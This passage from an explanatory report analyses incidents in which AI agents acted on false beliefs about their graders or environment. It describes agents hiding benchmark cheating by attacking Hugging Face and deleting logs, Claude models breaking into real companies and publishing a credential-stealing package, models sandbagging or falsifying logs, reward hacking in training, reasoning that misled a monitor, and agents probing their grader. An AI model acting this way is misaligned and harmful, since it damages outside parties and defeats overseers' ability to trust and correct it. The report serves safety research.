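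Ghosh's agents had at most 15 minutes and no network access, so they had little opportunity to interfere with the reviewer. The ExploitGym agents had days, internet access and hundreds of collaborators, and many of them treated the supposed reviewer as something to defeat.

### Fear of permanent disqualification

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Adrianne LaNeave argues that the agents' cover-up came from their belief that one forbidden act had permanently compromised them. In this account, an agent sees that it has done something wrong, expects condemnation, hides the evidence and does more damage while hiding it. The agents may have reasoned that hiding was useful or followed a pattern common in human stories, and LaNeave does not claim that they felt shame. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* describes the attack similarly.

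METR's record supports part of this argument, because some agents did or considered things that make sense only if they thought they had something to erase. PHASEONE[big] considered itself poisoned, and more than 15% of the assignments it gave other agents were directly about manipulating transcripts, a larger share than on the board as a whole. Some poisoned agents deleted logs even though they doubted it would help. Another considered crashing its own machine on purpose to get a "clean transcript".

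Much of the deception had a different purpose. An agent with an impossible task had to fake a proper capture even if it had never seen its flag. DUPB wanted to fake a capture even though it said that it was not poisoned and that its target still worked. Replacing the targets could help an agent stage a capture, but it could not remove an earlier appearance of the flag from the transcript. If the agents had believed in the transcript check but not in poisoning, they would have had less reason to delete logs or sacrifice their runs, and about as much reason to seek the grader's code.

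The agents also did little to hide their actions from people, which is more consistent with trying to get past one particular program than with trying to avoid exposure in general.

LaNeave proposes a test that could count against the argument. Researchers would tell agents exactly what the evaluator can see, what it penalizes and what happens if they admit a mistake. If these agents still imagined threats about as often as agents with unclear instructions, hiding would look more like a default habit than a response to their beliefs about the evaluator.

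### What happens when developers change the other conditions

After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often agents working on ExploitGym break into systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth when OpenAI used the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before its task) from one of its products, instead of the shorter, more general prompts it uses to evaluate research models.

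If the result holds up, developers can prevent most such break-ins without changing the model. But OpenAI has not published the underlying rates or named the model it tested, and it attributes the harness to ChatGPT in one part of its report and to Codex, its coding product, in another. It also changed the harness and the prompt together. The Codex prompt encourages agents to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, which may explain the result even if the agents were still wrong about how they were graded.

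In other studies, the effect of instructions on cheating varied widely. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of one set of short problems when told only to implement the function without changing the tests, but on 1% when told to stop and explain if a test was wrong. On the larger software tasks, the stricter wording reduced cheating only from 66% to 54%. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which covers machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, instructions that stressed valid results lowered the cheating rate by about 6 percentage points, from a starting rate above 50%.

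Letting agents stop can help more. Zhong and colleagues gave agents on the larger software tasks the option to report a faulty task to a human, which ended the run immediately. The cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, an older OpenAI model. The option had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

Zhang's agents could also stop, refuse or ask a human for help. In 150 runs in which no message falsely claimed they had permission to break the rule, none changed the protected test. Zhang did not run the same tasks without these options, so the options may not be why the agents did not change the test. When a message did falsely claim they had permission, they changed it in 3 of 52 runs.

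A similar option might have helped in July, because the agents saw no easy way to report a problem. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human about the hacking or cheating. One of them recognized a serious breach at Hugging Face and wrote, "We can notify? No user." An option to report an impossible task would have given agents like PHASEONE10841 another way to finish, without requiring OpenAI to reveal how the grader worked.

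## What other harm has come from agents misreading their grader or surroundings?

In the other well-documented cases, agents misunderstood their surroundings rather than their grader. Most were working on security exercises when they attacked real companies, which they described as simulated or as part of the exercise. A case resembles the July attack only if a false belief made the harm seem useful to the agent when it was not.

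Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence. In September 2026, it assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. By then it had searched about 481 million transcripts from testing and training and found no other incidents as serious.

### Exercises connected to the real internet

All four incidents began with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent must retrieve a flag from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The same outside company built all the exercises. The instructions wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner had left the exercises connected to the internet. The instructions also did not say which systems belonged to the exercise.

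An agent that trusts such instructions will infer that any server it can reach belongs to the exercise. The inference is reasonable, but it is based on a false statement by the people running the test. Still, the runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the models had many chances to notice the mistake.

When Anthropic disclosed three of the four incidents on July 30, it said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of a simulation. Anthropic had based this explanation on what the models wrote in their chains of thought, and withdrew it in September. Closer study suggested that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue with the task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and it varied a good deal between the incidents.

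### A malicious package on a public site

Claude Mythos 5's task was to hack a fictional company. It learned from a document that one of the company's users regularly installed a certain Python package. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software, so the model decided to register it and publish code that would steal credentials from the user's machine.

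PyPI requires an email address, and getting one took most of the run. Mythos 5 tried many email providers and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number before it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside machines then installed its package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One machine leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

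Mythos 5 wrote throughout that it was in a simulation. According to Virtualization Review (2026), two of its reasons were that it did not recognize the authorities that had issued the security certificates and that it thought a system date in 2026 pointed to a staged environment. Early on, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay. It then became fairly confident that the internet was simulated. When the security companies' scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted characters in the exercise.

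Anthropic doubts that this belief was entirely genuine. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each output from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labeled its evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. With these signs, it said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11% without them, but it went ahead about as often.

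The only correction that worked was a line stating outright that the server was on the public internet. When the researchers added it, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

By that measure, the model would have behaved better if it had known the truth, but the attack might still have been useful. Anthropic thinks registering the package may have been the intended solution, and the package might have reached the fictional user's machine if that machine could download from the real PyPI. Unlike the agents in July, which had nothing to gain from Hugging Face, Mythos 5 may have had something to gain from PyPI. The case fits only in part, because knowing the truth would mainly have given the model a moral reason to stop.

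The model's claims about a simulation also misled one of Anthropic's AI monitors. When Anthropic later ran the monitor on the transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the activity as permitted. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

### A search for a target that had shut down

An internal Anthropic research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, was partway through its exercise when the test environment automatically shut down the model's target after 24 hours. The model went looking for the target and reached the public internet.

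Unlike Mythos 5, this model investigated where it was. It ran tests and wrote about 50,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) on whether the internet was real. The evidence was mixed; for example, the security certificates were genuine, but some replies arrived implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. It then scanned the addresses around its old target (about 9,000 targets, according to Virtualization Review) and decided that the machines there were targets for other competitors.

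The machines belonged to unrelated organizations. The model tried to get into several of them and succeeded with one, where it downloaded files and installed a script for controlling the machine remotely. It stopped when it recognized the name of a real company and said that the company was outside the exercise.

There is better evidence here that the model believed what it wrote. When researchers paused the transcript and asked whether its targets were real, it consistently said they were not, except while it was openly weighing the question and at the end of the run. When they replayed its deliberation, it reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time. Its reasoning was still biased. A separate copy of the model judged 66% of the evidence to be a sign of the real internet, while the model judged 31% that way during the incident. The model also admitted at least some bias whenever researchers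 asked about it.

The false belief also explains why the attack seemed useful, since the neighboring machines had nothing to do with the exercise and could not have held the flag. The model backed off in every replay where Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real, and in none where the inserted statement was that the internet was simulated. Without either statement, the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays from the point where it had originally stopped, so its stopping in the real run was partly luck.

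The model had no good way to give up. Anthropic replayed the loss of the target with new instructions that let the model end a broken task without a penalty if it gave a valid reason. Anthropic did not tell the model in these instructions that the internet was real, but it still quit within four turns every time.

### A real company with the fictional target's name

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions without managing to break in, it searched for anything else that belonged to the company. It found a real business that had a nearly identical name and a website it could reach.

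Opus 4.7 knew that the business was real. Anthropic's summary of its reasoning includes the phrases "real website" and "real app users." But the model wrongly assumed that the business was related to the exercise because the names matched and the site was reachable. It downloaded all users' email addresses, read their data and chat histories, and deleted a user account. It stopped when the site's server no longer responded. The same mistake about the same company occurred in three other runs of the exercise.

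Reading the user list was an obvious step toward finding a name. The agent also deleted an account, which had no obvious use in that search and may have been carelessness. Even so, the agent destroyed live data that it believed was part of a test.

Evidence left by one run may have misled the model in another. Opus 4.7 found accounts on the site with names such as "ctf@example.com" (CTF stands for capture the flag), which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created. The model later considered whether the organizers had added one of the users as the flag.

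When researchers paused the transcript and asked, the model said that it had permission to access the system in 75% of its answers. But it was far from certain. Asked to divide its confidence between three explanations, it gave these average probabilities:

- 47% that the company was real and had an arrangement with the organizers
- 27% that the organizers had built the site for the exercise
- 25% that the company was real and had no connection with the exercise

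We would expect a human security tester who saw a one-in-four chance that they were attacking strangers to ask someone before continuing. The model kept going, much like an agent that acts on a small suspicion about its grader because it gives too little weight to the harm.

Anthropic's replays show that the model was wrong about the limits of the exercise, not about whether the world was real. In unmodified replays, it interacted with the company's site about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference, since the model had already identified the business as real. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and most of those interactions only involved reading. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. The case clearly fits here, since the real company's users also had no connection with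 the answer.

### A model that tried to quit

The earliest of the four incidents dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It realized it could no longer finish and used a command to end the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. It tried to give up seven more times.

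In between, the model found an outside party's machine and got administrator access with a password from a file. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make access easier and read one person's private information. The session ended when the model used up its token budget.

This model never described its surroundings as simulated. It treated the machines as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages, and considered that they might belong to someone else in about 1%. When researchers questioned it later, it never said the machines most likely belonged to an unrelated third party.

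This case fits as well, because the outside machine could not have helped with the exercise. However, Anthropic has not tested whether the model would have stopped if it had known. A working exit command would probably have ended the run before the attack, and it may have been a simpler fix than correcting the belief.

### The UK government's tests

AISI had a similar incident between July 25 and 28, 2026. But according to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters to find out what they could do.

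Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, did no real-world harm.

According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, an agent in the most serious run pressed human reviewers and their AI coding tools to run malicious code. After someone questioned its actions, it altered earlier records and considered continuing under another identity.

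The accounts differ on what the agents were told about the rules. Out-Law cites AISI as saying it had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet, but OpenAI says its model's two actions broke restrictions in the test's instructions. If OpenAI is right, those two actions may have been ordinary rule-breaking.

It is also unclear whether the agents believed the reviewers were real people. Hiding evidence from the reviewers would make sense either way, because an agent that thinks it is playing against scripted characters may still want to fool them.

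In a later experiment, Anthropic gave agents a simulated exercise that they could not solve within the stated limits, along with opportunities to publish malicious packages, attack outside services and deceive code reviewers. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. In about three-quarters of those harmful runs, it seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it described the infrastructure as real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. It never did severe harm while stating that both the infrastructure and the people were real.

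Mythos 5 may have reasoned the same way in AISI's tests. But Anthropic's exercise really was a simulation, so what the model said there was largely true, and an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior.

In a May 2026 test, Google's Gemini got into the websites of three real companies by guessing. Google says the model stopped each time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), but it is not clear whether Gemini mistook the sites for part of the test.

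### A false tip about a murder

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed several less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police.

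Haiku 4.5 had instructions never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had no instruction against submitting forms in general. On July 18, it sent the police a message claiming to remember "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty.

The police treated the tip as spam and did not pass it on to investigators. Anthropic discovered it only on September 28 and told the police in early October. The department called the delay unacceptable.

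There is no record of whether Haiku 4.5 believed the site was simulated, so this case cannot count as an example of harm from a false belief. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model seems to have been producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. That explanation describes the model's purpose but does not say that it believed the site was fake. Haiku 4.5 may have thought that nobody would read the tip, or it may not have considered the question. It may also have relied on its instructions, which it would have read correctly, since they allowed forms.

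*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports a similar case from the October disclosure, in which a Claude model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped just before that step. A model might do that because it thinks the form is a copy, or because it has lost track of the instruction to stop.

### Agents that understood their situation

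The other cases in the October disclosure provide a contrast. In one, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool it needed on a university's website. It found a script on the university's server that returned any file on request, used it to read the script's own code, and found a flaw that let it run commands on the server. In another, Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the required fee.

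Anthropic describes most of these cases as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. No false belief is needed to explain them, since the flaw did let the model run commands and the token did open the database. Telling the models more about their surroundings would not have removed their reason to work around the restrictions.

Agents can also be right about a weak grader. NIST's 2025 discussion of cheating describes a model that crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw and still passed the test. Atinafu and Cohen's agents, which edited their scoring script, had also identified their grader correctly.

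Many milder examples come from Mythos 5's training. Anthropic flagged about 2% to 3% of the model's training episodes because it had justified getting around a rule it had recognized. In 42% of those episodes, it argued that the tests would not check whether it followed the rule. It often argued this in tasks that didn't enforce their own rules, so it was probably right in many cases.

During training, Mythos 5 was also right when it said its surroundings were simulated. On some practice websites, it guessed passwords, reset other people's accounts or paid with a colleague's credit card, and justified this by saying the site was not real. No colleague lost money, but the model did real damage when it used the same argument on PyPI.

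In all the clear cases below, agents were wrong about which systems belonged to an exercise. None of these cases repeats the central feature of the July attack, in which agents worked for days to defeat a check that did not exist.

| Case | False belief | Harm as a means to an end | Pointless given the truth | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic research model enters a neighboring system | Yes: the internet was a replica | Yes | Yes | Clear |
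| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a company with a similar name | Yes: the company was part of the exercise | Yes, except perhaps the deletion | Yes | Clear |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 enters an outside machine | Yes: the machine was part of the exercise | Yes | Yes | Clear |
| Claude Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | Stated, but doubtful | Yes | Possibly not | Partial |
| Agents target real people in AISI's tests | Unclear | Probably | Unclear | Unknown |
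| Gemini enters three companies' websites | Unclear | Probably | Unclear | Unknown |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip | None on record | Unclear | Unclear | Unknown |
| Claude submits government forms | None on record | Unclear | Unclear | Unknown |
| Claude models get around a blocked tool and a fee | None needed | Yes | No | None |
| Model crashes a server and passes NIST's test | None needed | Yes | No | None |

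## Where do an agent's beliefs about its grader come from, and why do false ones last?

During training, models learn to think about graders because doing so helps them score higher. The belief behind the Hugging Face attack came from what OpenAI's agents had read about their test. It lasted because no agent saw a result that contradicted it, and because hundreds of copies of the same model passed it to each other.

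### Why training rewards guessing

Suppose a model in training has to write a function that sorts a list of dates and passes hidden tests. The task description doesn't specify what to do with an empty list. A model that considers what the tests might include will probably handle the empty list, so it will pass more often than a model that only follows the description. The training algorithm then reinforces everything the model wrote in its successful attempts, including its reasoning about the tests.

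A common form of reinforcement learning reinforces an attempt to the extent that it beats the average score for the task. Suppose a model reasons about the grader in a share h of its attempts, and these attempts pass at a rate a while the others pass at a rate b. The average is then h × a + (1 − h) × b, and the attempts with such reasoning beat it by (1 − h) × (a − b). This margin is positive whenever a is greater than b, so the model learns to reason about the grader more often. For example, if the model does this in 20% of its attempts, and it raises the pass rate from 50% to 60%, those attempts beat the average by 8 percentage points.

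A model could guess wrong about its grader most of the time and still gain reward overall, as long as its wrong guesses lose it little reward. Expecting a strict check that doesn't exist is often such a harmless mistake in training. An agent that does a task properly because it expects the check gets full marks, so training doesn't correct the belief. If an agent takes a shortcut because it wrongly expects a lenient grader, it loses points, and training makes that shortcut rarer. If this reasoning is right, trained models should overestimate how strictly they are checked more often than they underestimate it.

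### Metagaming in o3

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied how metagaming developed in OpenAI's o3. They compared versions of the model from reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its abilities, before any safety training. An AI monitor read the chains of thought and flagged reasoning about graders or oversight.

At the start of this stretch of training, o3 wrote in 2% of its attempts at alignment tests (tests of whether it behaves as its developers want) that it might be in one. By the end, the share had risen to 20.6%, although this stretch included no alignment tests. On hard engineering tasks, o3 never wrote that it was in an alignment test, but metagaming in the broader sense increased there too. The model also began to search its surroundings for a grader it assumed was there.

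In a test where o3 could falsify a log, metagaming became steadily more common while the length of its reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase. The stakes of the test also mattered. In a test called Sandbagging QA, the model learns that scoring above a certain level will block its deployment, which gives it a reason to underperform on purpose, or sandbag. Its reasoning about being evaluated increased over training in this version, but not when the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would block deployment.

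These results fit the idea that training rewards guessing, but they don't prove it, because they don't show that the increase in metagaming raised o3's scores. Successful reward hacking remained very rare in the training tasks over the same period, so if the guesses did help, they probably helped mostly in legitimate ways, such as anticipating hidden tests.

Some guesses were good. In one test, o3 filled in a private survey that would decide what it could do in a later deployment. It then had to give a copy of its answers to a safety board, which would deny it upgrades if it seemed too power-seeking. o3 took its instructions to mean that the board couldn't check the copy ("So we can lie"), but then considered that a "hidden evaluation" might compare the two sets of answers. This was close to the truth, because the test was designed to find out whether o3 would change its answers.

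In a transcript from Sandbagging QA, o3 got the scoring backward. The researchers wanted the model to answer as well as it could despite a threat to its deployment. o3 recognized that it was being tested, but concluded that the test measured whether it was clever enough to underperform. It considered whether a low score would make it look incompetent, decided that nobody would think so because ChatGPT normally does well, and answered badly on purpose to show that it was clever.

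This may not be why it underperformed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that nobody can tell why the model misbehaved just by reading its chain of thought, which often includes many incompatible explanations. The model's vocabulary can also mislead, since over training o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it, and the researchers only noticed this after reading many transcripts by hand. Still, Højmark and colleagues found that planting beliefs about a grader can change what a model does.

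OpenAI then gave o3 safety training and released it. The effect on metagaming varied greatly between tests:

| Test | Metagaming before and after | Misbehavior before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task: does the model claim to have finished it? | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |
| Sandbagging QA: does the model underperform on purpose? | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Log falsification: does the model hide a reading above the limit? | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

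The large drop in the log test could mean that o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons, or that it had stopped writing down its guesses about what a test rewards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. They also suggest that safety training might not end the guessing, because a model that loses points for a wrong guess can more easily change the guess than start reasoning about what would help the user.

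Models seldom write down such thoughts in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of recent conversations with Codex inside OpenAI, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The July agents, by contrast, were working on a difficult test and knew it was a test.

### Cheating that training rewarded

The research model behind most of the attack had learned more directly how to get past graders. OpenAI reviewed its training and found that cheating had sometimes earned a reward and had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

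In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original program. It could only send inputs to the hidden library and check whether its own version gave the same outputs. The agent found a flaw that let it write files to where the library was stored, and used this to access the original program and copy it exactly. The copy earned a positive reward, so training made this sort of behavior more likely.

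Most of the cheating was simpler, such as finding the answer on a public website or in a project's version history. OpenAI says it is hard to decide in training what counts as cheating, because developers often want an agent to find a shortcut.

Agents also learned to probe the computer systems around their tasks, especially when a tool or internet access they expected was missing. One agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular update time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent explored until it found that its browser had administrator rights, then used them to change the time, which also earned a reward. OpenAI found that such probing increased over one of the training runs behind the research model.

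Training reinforced what both of these agents did because they were right about what would earn points. The examples explain why the July agents were willing to break into things better than they explain why those agents believed there was a transcript check. Training may also have contributed to that belief. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. A model that trains while its developers keep fixing such flaws will find that easy cheats often stop working, and it may come to expect that its next cheat will be caught.

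### What the agents had read

The agents based their belief on their instructions, which ruled out any approach except exploiting the specified vulnerability, and on the ExploitGym paper, which describes a judge.

The ExploitGym paper was good evidence of how OpenAI scored its own tests. Academics designed the benchmark, but OpenAI researchers co-wrote the paper, and Wang and colleagues write that their industry partners commented on the design and helped run some of the experiments. The paper's score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 counts only attempts that the judge approved. An agent that knew OpenAI was running it on ExploitGym therefore had good reason to expect the same scoring.

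Transcript checks are a normal part of this kind of test. *CyberBinGym* (2026), a benchmark for attacking software without its source code, has almost the same rule. An agent gets credit for an attack only if its flag is correct and its run passes an audit of how it obtained the flag. The benchmark appeared in November, too late to have influenced the agents.

There was some evidence on the other side. Wang and colleagues stopped their agents after two hours, but many of the July agents ran for days, so an agent that had read the paper could tell that OpenAI was not following the published procedure exactly. A statement that other approaches will fail can also go unenforced, and Claude Mythos 5 often guessed that rules in its own training were not enforced.

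On balance, it was reasonable for the agents to think that a transcript check was likely. It was not reasonable to be certain.

### No agent saw its result

An agent could only have learned how the grader worked by submitting a computed flag and seeing it pass. But according to METR, the agents were shut down after submitting, so an agent that passed with a computed flag couldn't tell the others.

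Later versions of the model could not learn from the result either, because the July runs were an evaluation and their scores did not change the model. If computed flags had kept passing in training, the model would have learned to submit them more often.

Some agents tried to find out anyway by leaving behind small programs to report on the grader. Agent 49903 proposed this, and several agents that were running out of budget tried it on the morning of July 9. Some set off their own programs by mistake and apologized for the false alarm. A few programs sent back a real signal, but most of these signals showed only that something had read the flag.

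The effort then faded until PHASEONE[big], which coordinated much of the board's work, took it up again. It wanted to know exactly how the grading command ran and, if possible, whether the agent that had submitted its answer had passed. Several attempts failed on July 10. Early on July 11, a dozen or more agents offered help to the agent URI23816B, whose program sent back the beginning of the command that started the grader. METR does not describe any program that reported a pass or a fail.

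Without a verdict, the agents could not tell from these reports whether the transcript check existed. The real grader and the one they imagined would both have started by comparing flags, and the imagined transcript check would probably have run on another machine. In either case, an agent's program would have detected something reading the flag, but not whether a second check ran elsewhere.

The agents also had little reason to submit a computed flag early to see whether it would pass. Let p be the probability an agent assigns to there being a transcript check, and let s be the chance that more work would find a way past it. An agent that submits its computed flag immediately expects to pass with probability 1 − p. If it keeps working and submits at the end of its budget, it expects to pass with probability 1 − p + p × s, provided the work doesn't break its run.

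With p at 10% and s at 20%, waiting raises the chance of passing from 90% to 92%. An agent could therefore justify continuing even if it thought the check was unlikely, because it could submit the same flag later. The calculation ignores any harm the extra work does to other people, and few of these agents gave that harm much weight.

### How a guess became common knowledge

The agents wrote most of their messages as folder names, which had room for a conclusion but hardly any for the evidence behind it. They soon dropped the cautious "may" from an early warning. When PHASEONE10841 wrote to PHASEONE[big], it stated "STRICT_CAUSAL" as a fact about the grader, next to details of its own remaining budget.

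PHASEONE[big] then passed work on to many other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that 9 had received assignments from PHASEONE[big], directly or through other agents. An agent with such an assignment would be trying to defeat the check without necessarily having considered whether the check existed.

The agents also relied on each other's work to avoid repeating it. PHASEONE[big] read in its predecessor's notes that someone had already inspected the source code of the software that controlled the targets, and decided it didn't need to look for itself. This is a sensible way to divide up work, but later agents may never see how weak the evidence for an early conclusion was.

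Training may have made the agents more willing to trust such notes. OpenAI found that, in rare cases during training, agents had left notes in shared systems that other agents used to collaborate, and that training had reinforced this behavior. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, became much more common. The research model had also trained while agents were using an earlier message board. It had probably learned that notes from other agents were useful, although a note about a missing file is much easier to verify than a claim about a grader.

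Nearly all the agents ran on the same model, so their agreement was weak evidence. Agreement among people who reach a conclusion independently is stronger evidence because they would probably have made different mistakes. Copies of one model that read the same instructions and the same paper tend to make the same mistake, so a hundred of them agreeing that the grader reads transcripts may be little better evidence than one of them saying so.

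The record contains several signs that the agents thought alike. They often understood each other's messages immediately, even when the messages seemed to contain too little information to make sense. METR suggests this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. About five hours apart, two agents also thought of having a personal mailbox on the board, and METR believes the second did not get the idea from the first.

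METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts for its investigation, and found that Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Reviewing a transcript is different from working alongside another agent, but a model that adopts an agent's view this way is unlikely to be good at questioning what its copies believe.

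However, the agents could correct each other when they had evidence. When their machines began to crash and restart, they first suspected that the machines were running out of memory. That theory lost support as more machines restarted and many agents reported that theirs had been using little memory. When a prediction about the next restarts was wrong, other agents quickly pointed this out.

The agents that dropped these theories and the agents that kept believing in the transcript check were copies of the same model and used the same message board. But the first group kept getting new evidence about the crashes from further restarts, while no agent ever reported that its computed flag had passed.

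## How does acting on a false belief differ from having learned the wrong goal?

An agent may do harm because it misunderstands how it is scored, or because training gave it a goal its developers did not intend. Telling the agent how it is actually scored would stop the harm only in the first case. In the second, the developers would have to change the agent's training or limit what it can do. A false belief and a wrong goal can produce the same actions, and they can also occur together, as they probably did in July.

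### The agent that ran past the coin

The standard example of a wrongly learned goal comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When they tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

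Langosco and colleagues call learning the wrong goal "goal misgeneralization." In a new environment, the agent still acts capably but earns little reward because it seems to pursue a different reward from the one its developers used in training. If an agent scored badly because it kept running into walls, that would be a failure of ability instead.

A precise definition of goal misgeneralization compares two probabilities. The first is how likely the agent's path would be if something pursuing a reward had produced it, averaged over the rewards it might be pursuing. The second is how likely the path would be if a program with no goal had produced it. An agent shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new levels and the first probability is higher than the second on average.

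The agent could learn the wrong goal because the coin was at the end of every training level. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), describes a training method that produced an agent with the right goal. This agent practiced on levels with moved coins but received no information about rewards there. The original rewards were therefore correct but left open which goal an agent would learn.

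*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition to models trained in other ways. The model must have received correct feedback in training, still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, and behave in a way that fits some other goal instead. A model counts as capable if a small adjustment, such as a better prompt, gets it to do the task well. The definition does not require the model to represent its goal internally or "desire" to pursue it.

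One invented example is an AI assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, it knows she prefers video calls but still tries to book a table, and it misleads her about the risk of infection to get her to agree. The assistant has no false belief about what Alice wants, so telling it her preference again would not help.

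### Combining a wrong aim with a false belief

An agent can aim at the task its designers intended or at a passing score, and in either case it can be right or wrong about the scoring. This gives four combinations:

| | True belief about the scoring | False belief about the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Aims at the intended task | Claude Opus 5.5 reports a faulty test in Vaid's experiments, although it has seen a cheat pass | An agent working on Terminal-Bench saves a good script in a sensible place where the tests do not look |
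| Aims at the score | Atinafu and Cohen's agents edit the script that computes their score | OpenAI's agents try to deceive a transcript check that does not exist |

Nobody can observe an agent's aim directly, so classifying these cases is partly guesswork. For example, Opus 5.5 may have reported the faulty test because it expected a penalty for cheating.

A false belief about the scoring is much more dangerous in an agent that aims at the score. An agent that only wants to do the task as intended has little reason to care about the scoring, except as a clue to what its designers want. In the invented case of the sales-report script, such an agent might delete the colleague's simulation results because it mistook the disk limit for a company rule. But it would have reason to hesitate, because its designers would not want it to destroy a colleague's work.

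The July agents knew what their designers wanted, but one was prepared to pass without following the rule. According to METR, this agent noted that its approach might produce the correct flag without using the specified vulnerability, but decided to attack other infrastructure as a backup because its task might be impossible.

The attack probably required both a wrong aim and a false belief. An agent that aimed at the intended task would have tried to exploit the specified flaw, even if it believed there was a transcript check, and would have reported if the exploit was impossible. If an agent aimed at the score but knew how the grader worked, it would have submitted the flag it had computed. Most of the agents that joined the attack seem to have wanted to pass and believed they would fail even if they submitted the correct flag.

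### Was the training feedback correct?

Goal misgeneralization is only one way a system can end up with the wrong aim. Shah and colleagues distinguish between what designers want, what their scoring rewards and what the system ends up pursuing. The fault is misspecification if the scoring rewards something the designers do not want, and goal misgeneralization if the scoring is right but the system learns to pursue something else.

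It can be hard to tell which of these occurred. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained with human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. If the raters had mostly seen innocent questions, the model could have learned to give informative answers to everything, even though all its feedback was correct. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback itself was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that raters had disagreed about such answers, and Shah and colleagues left the question open.

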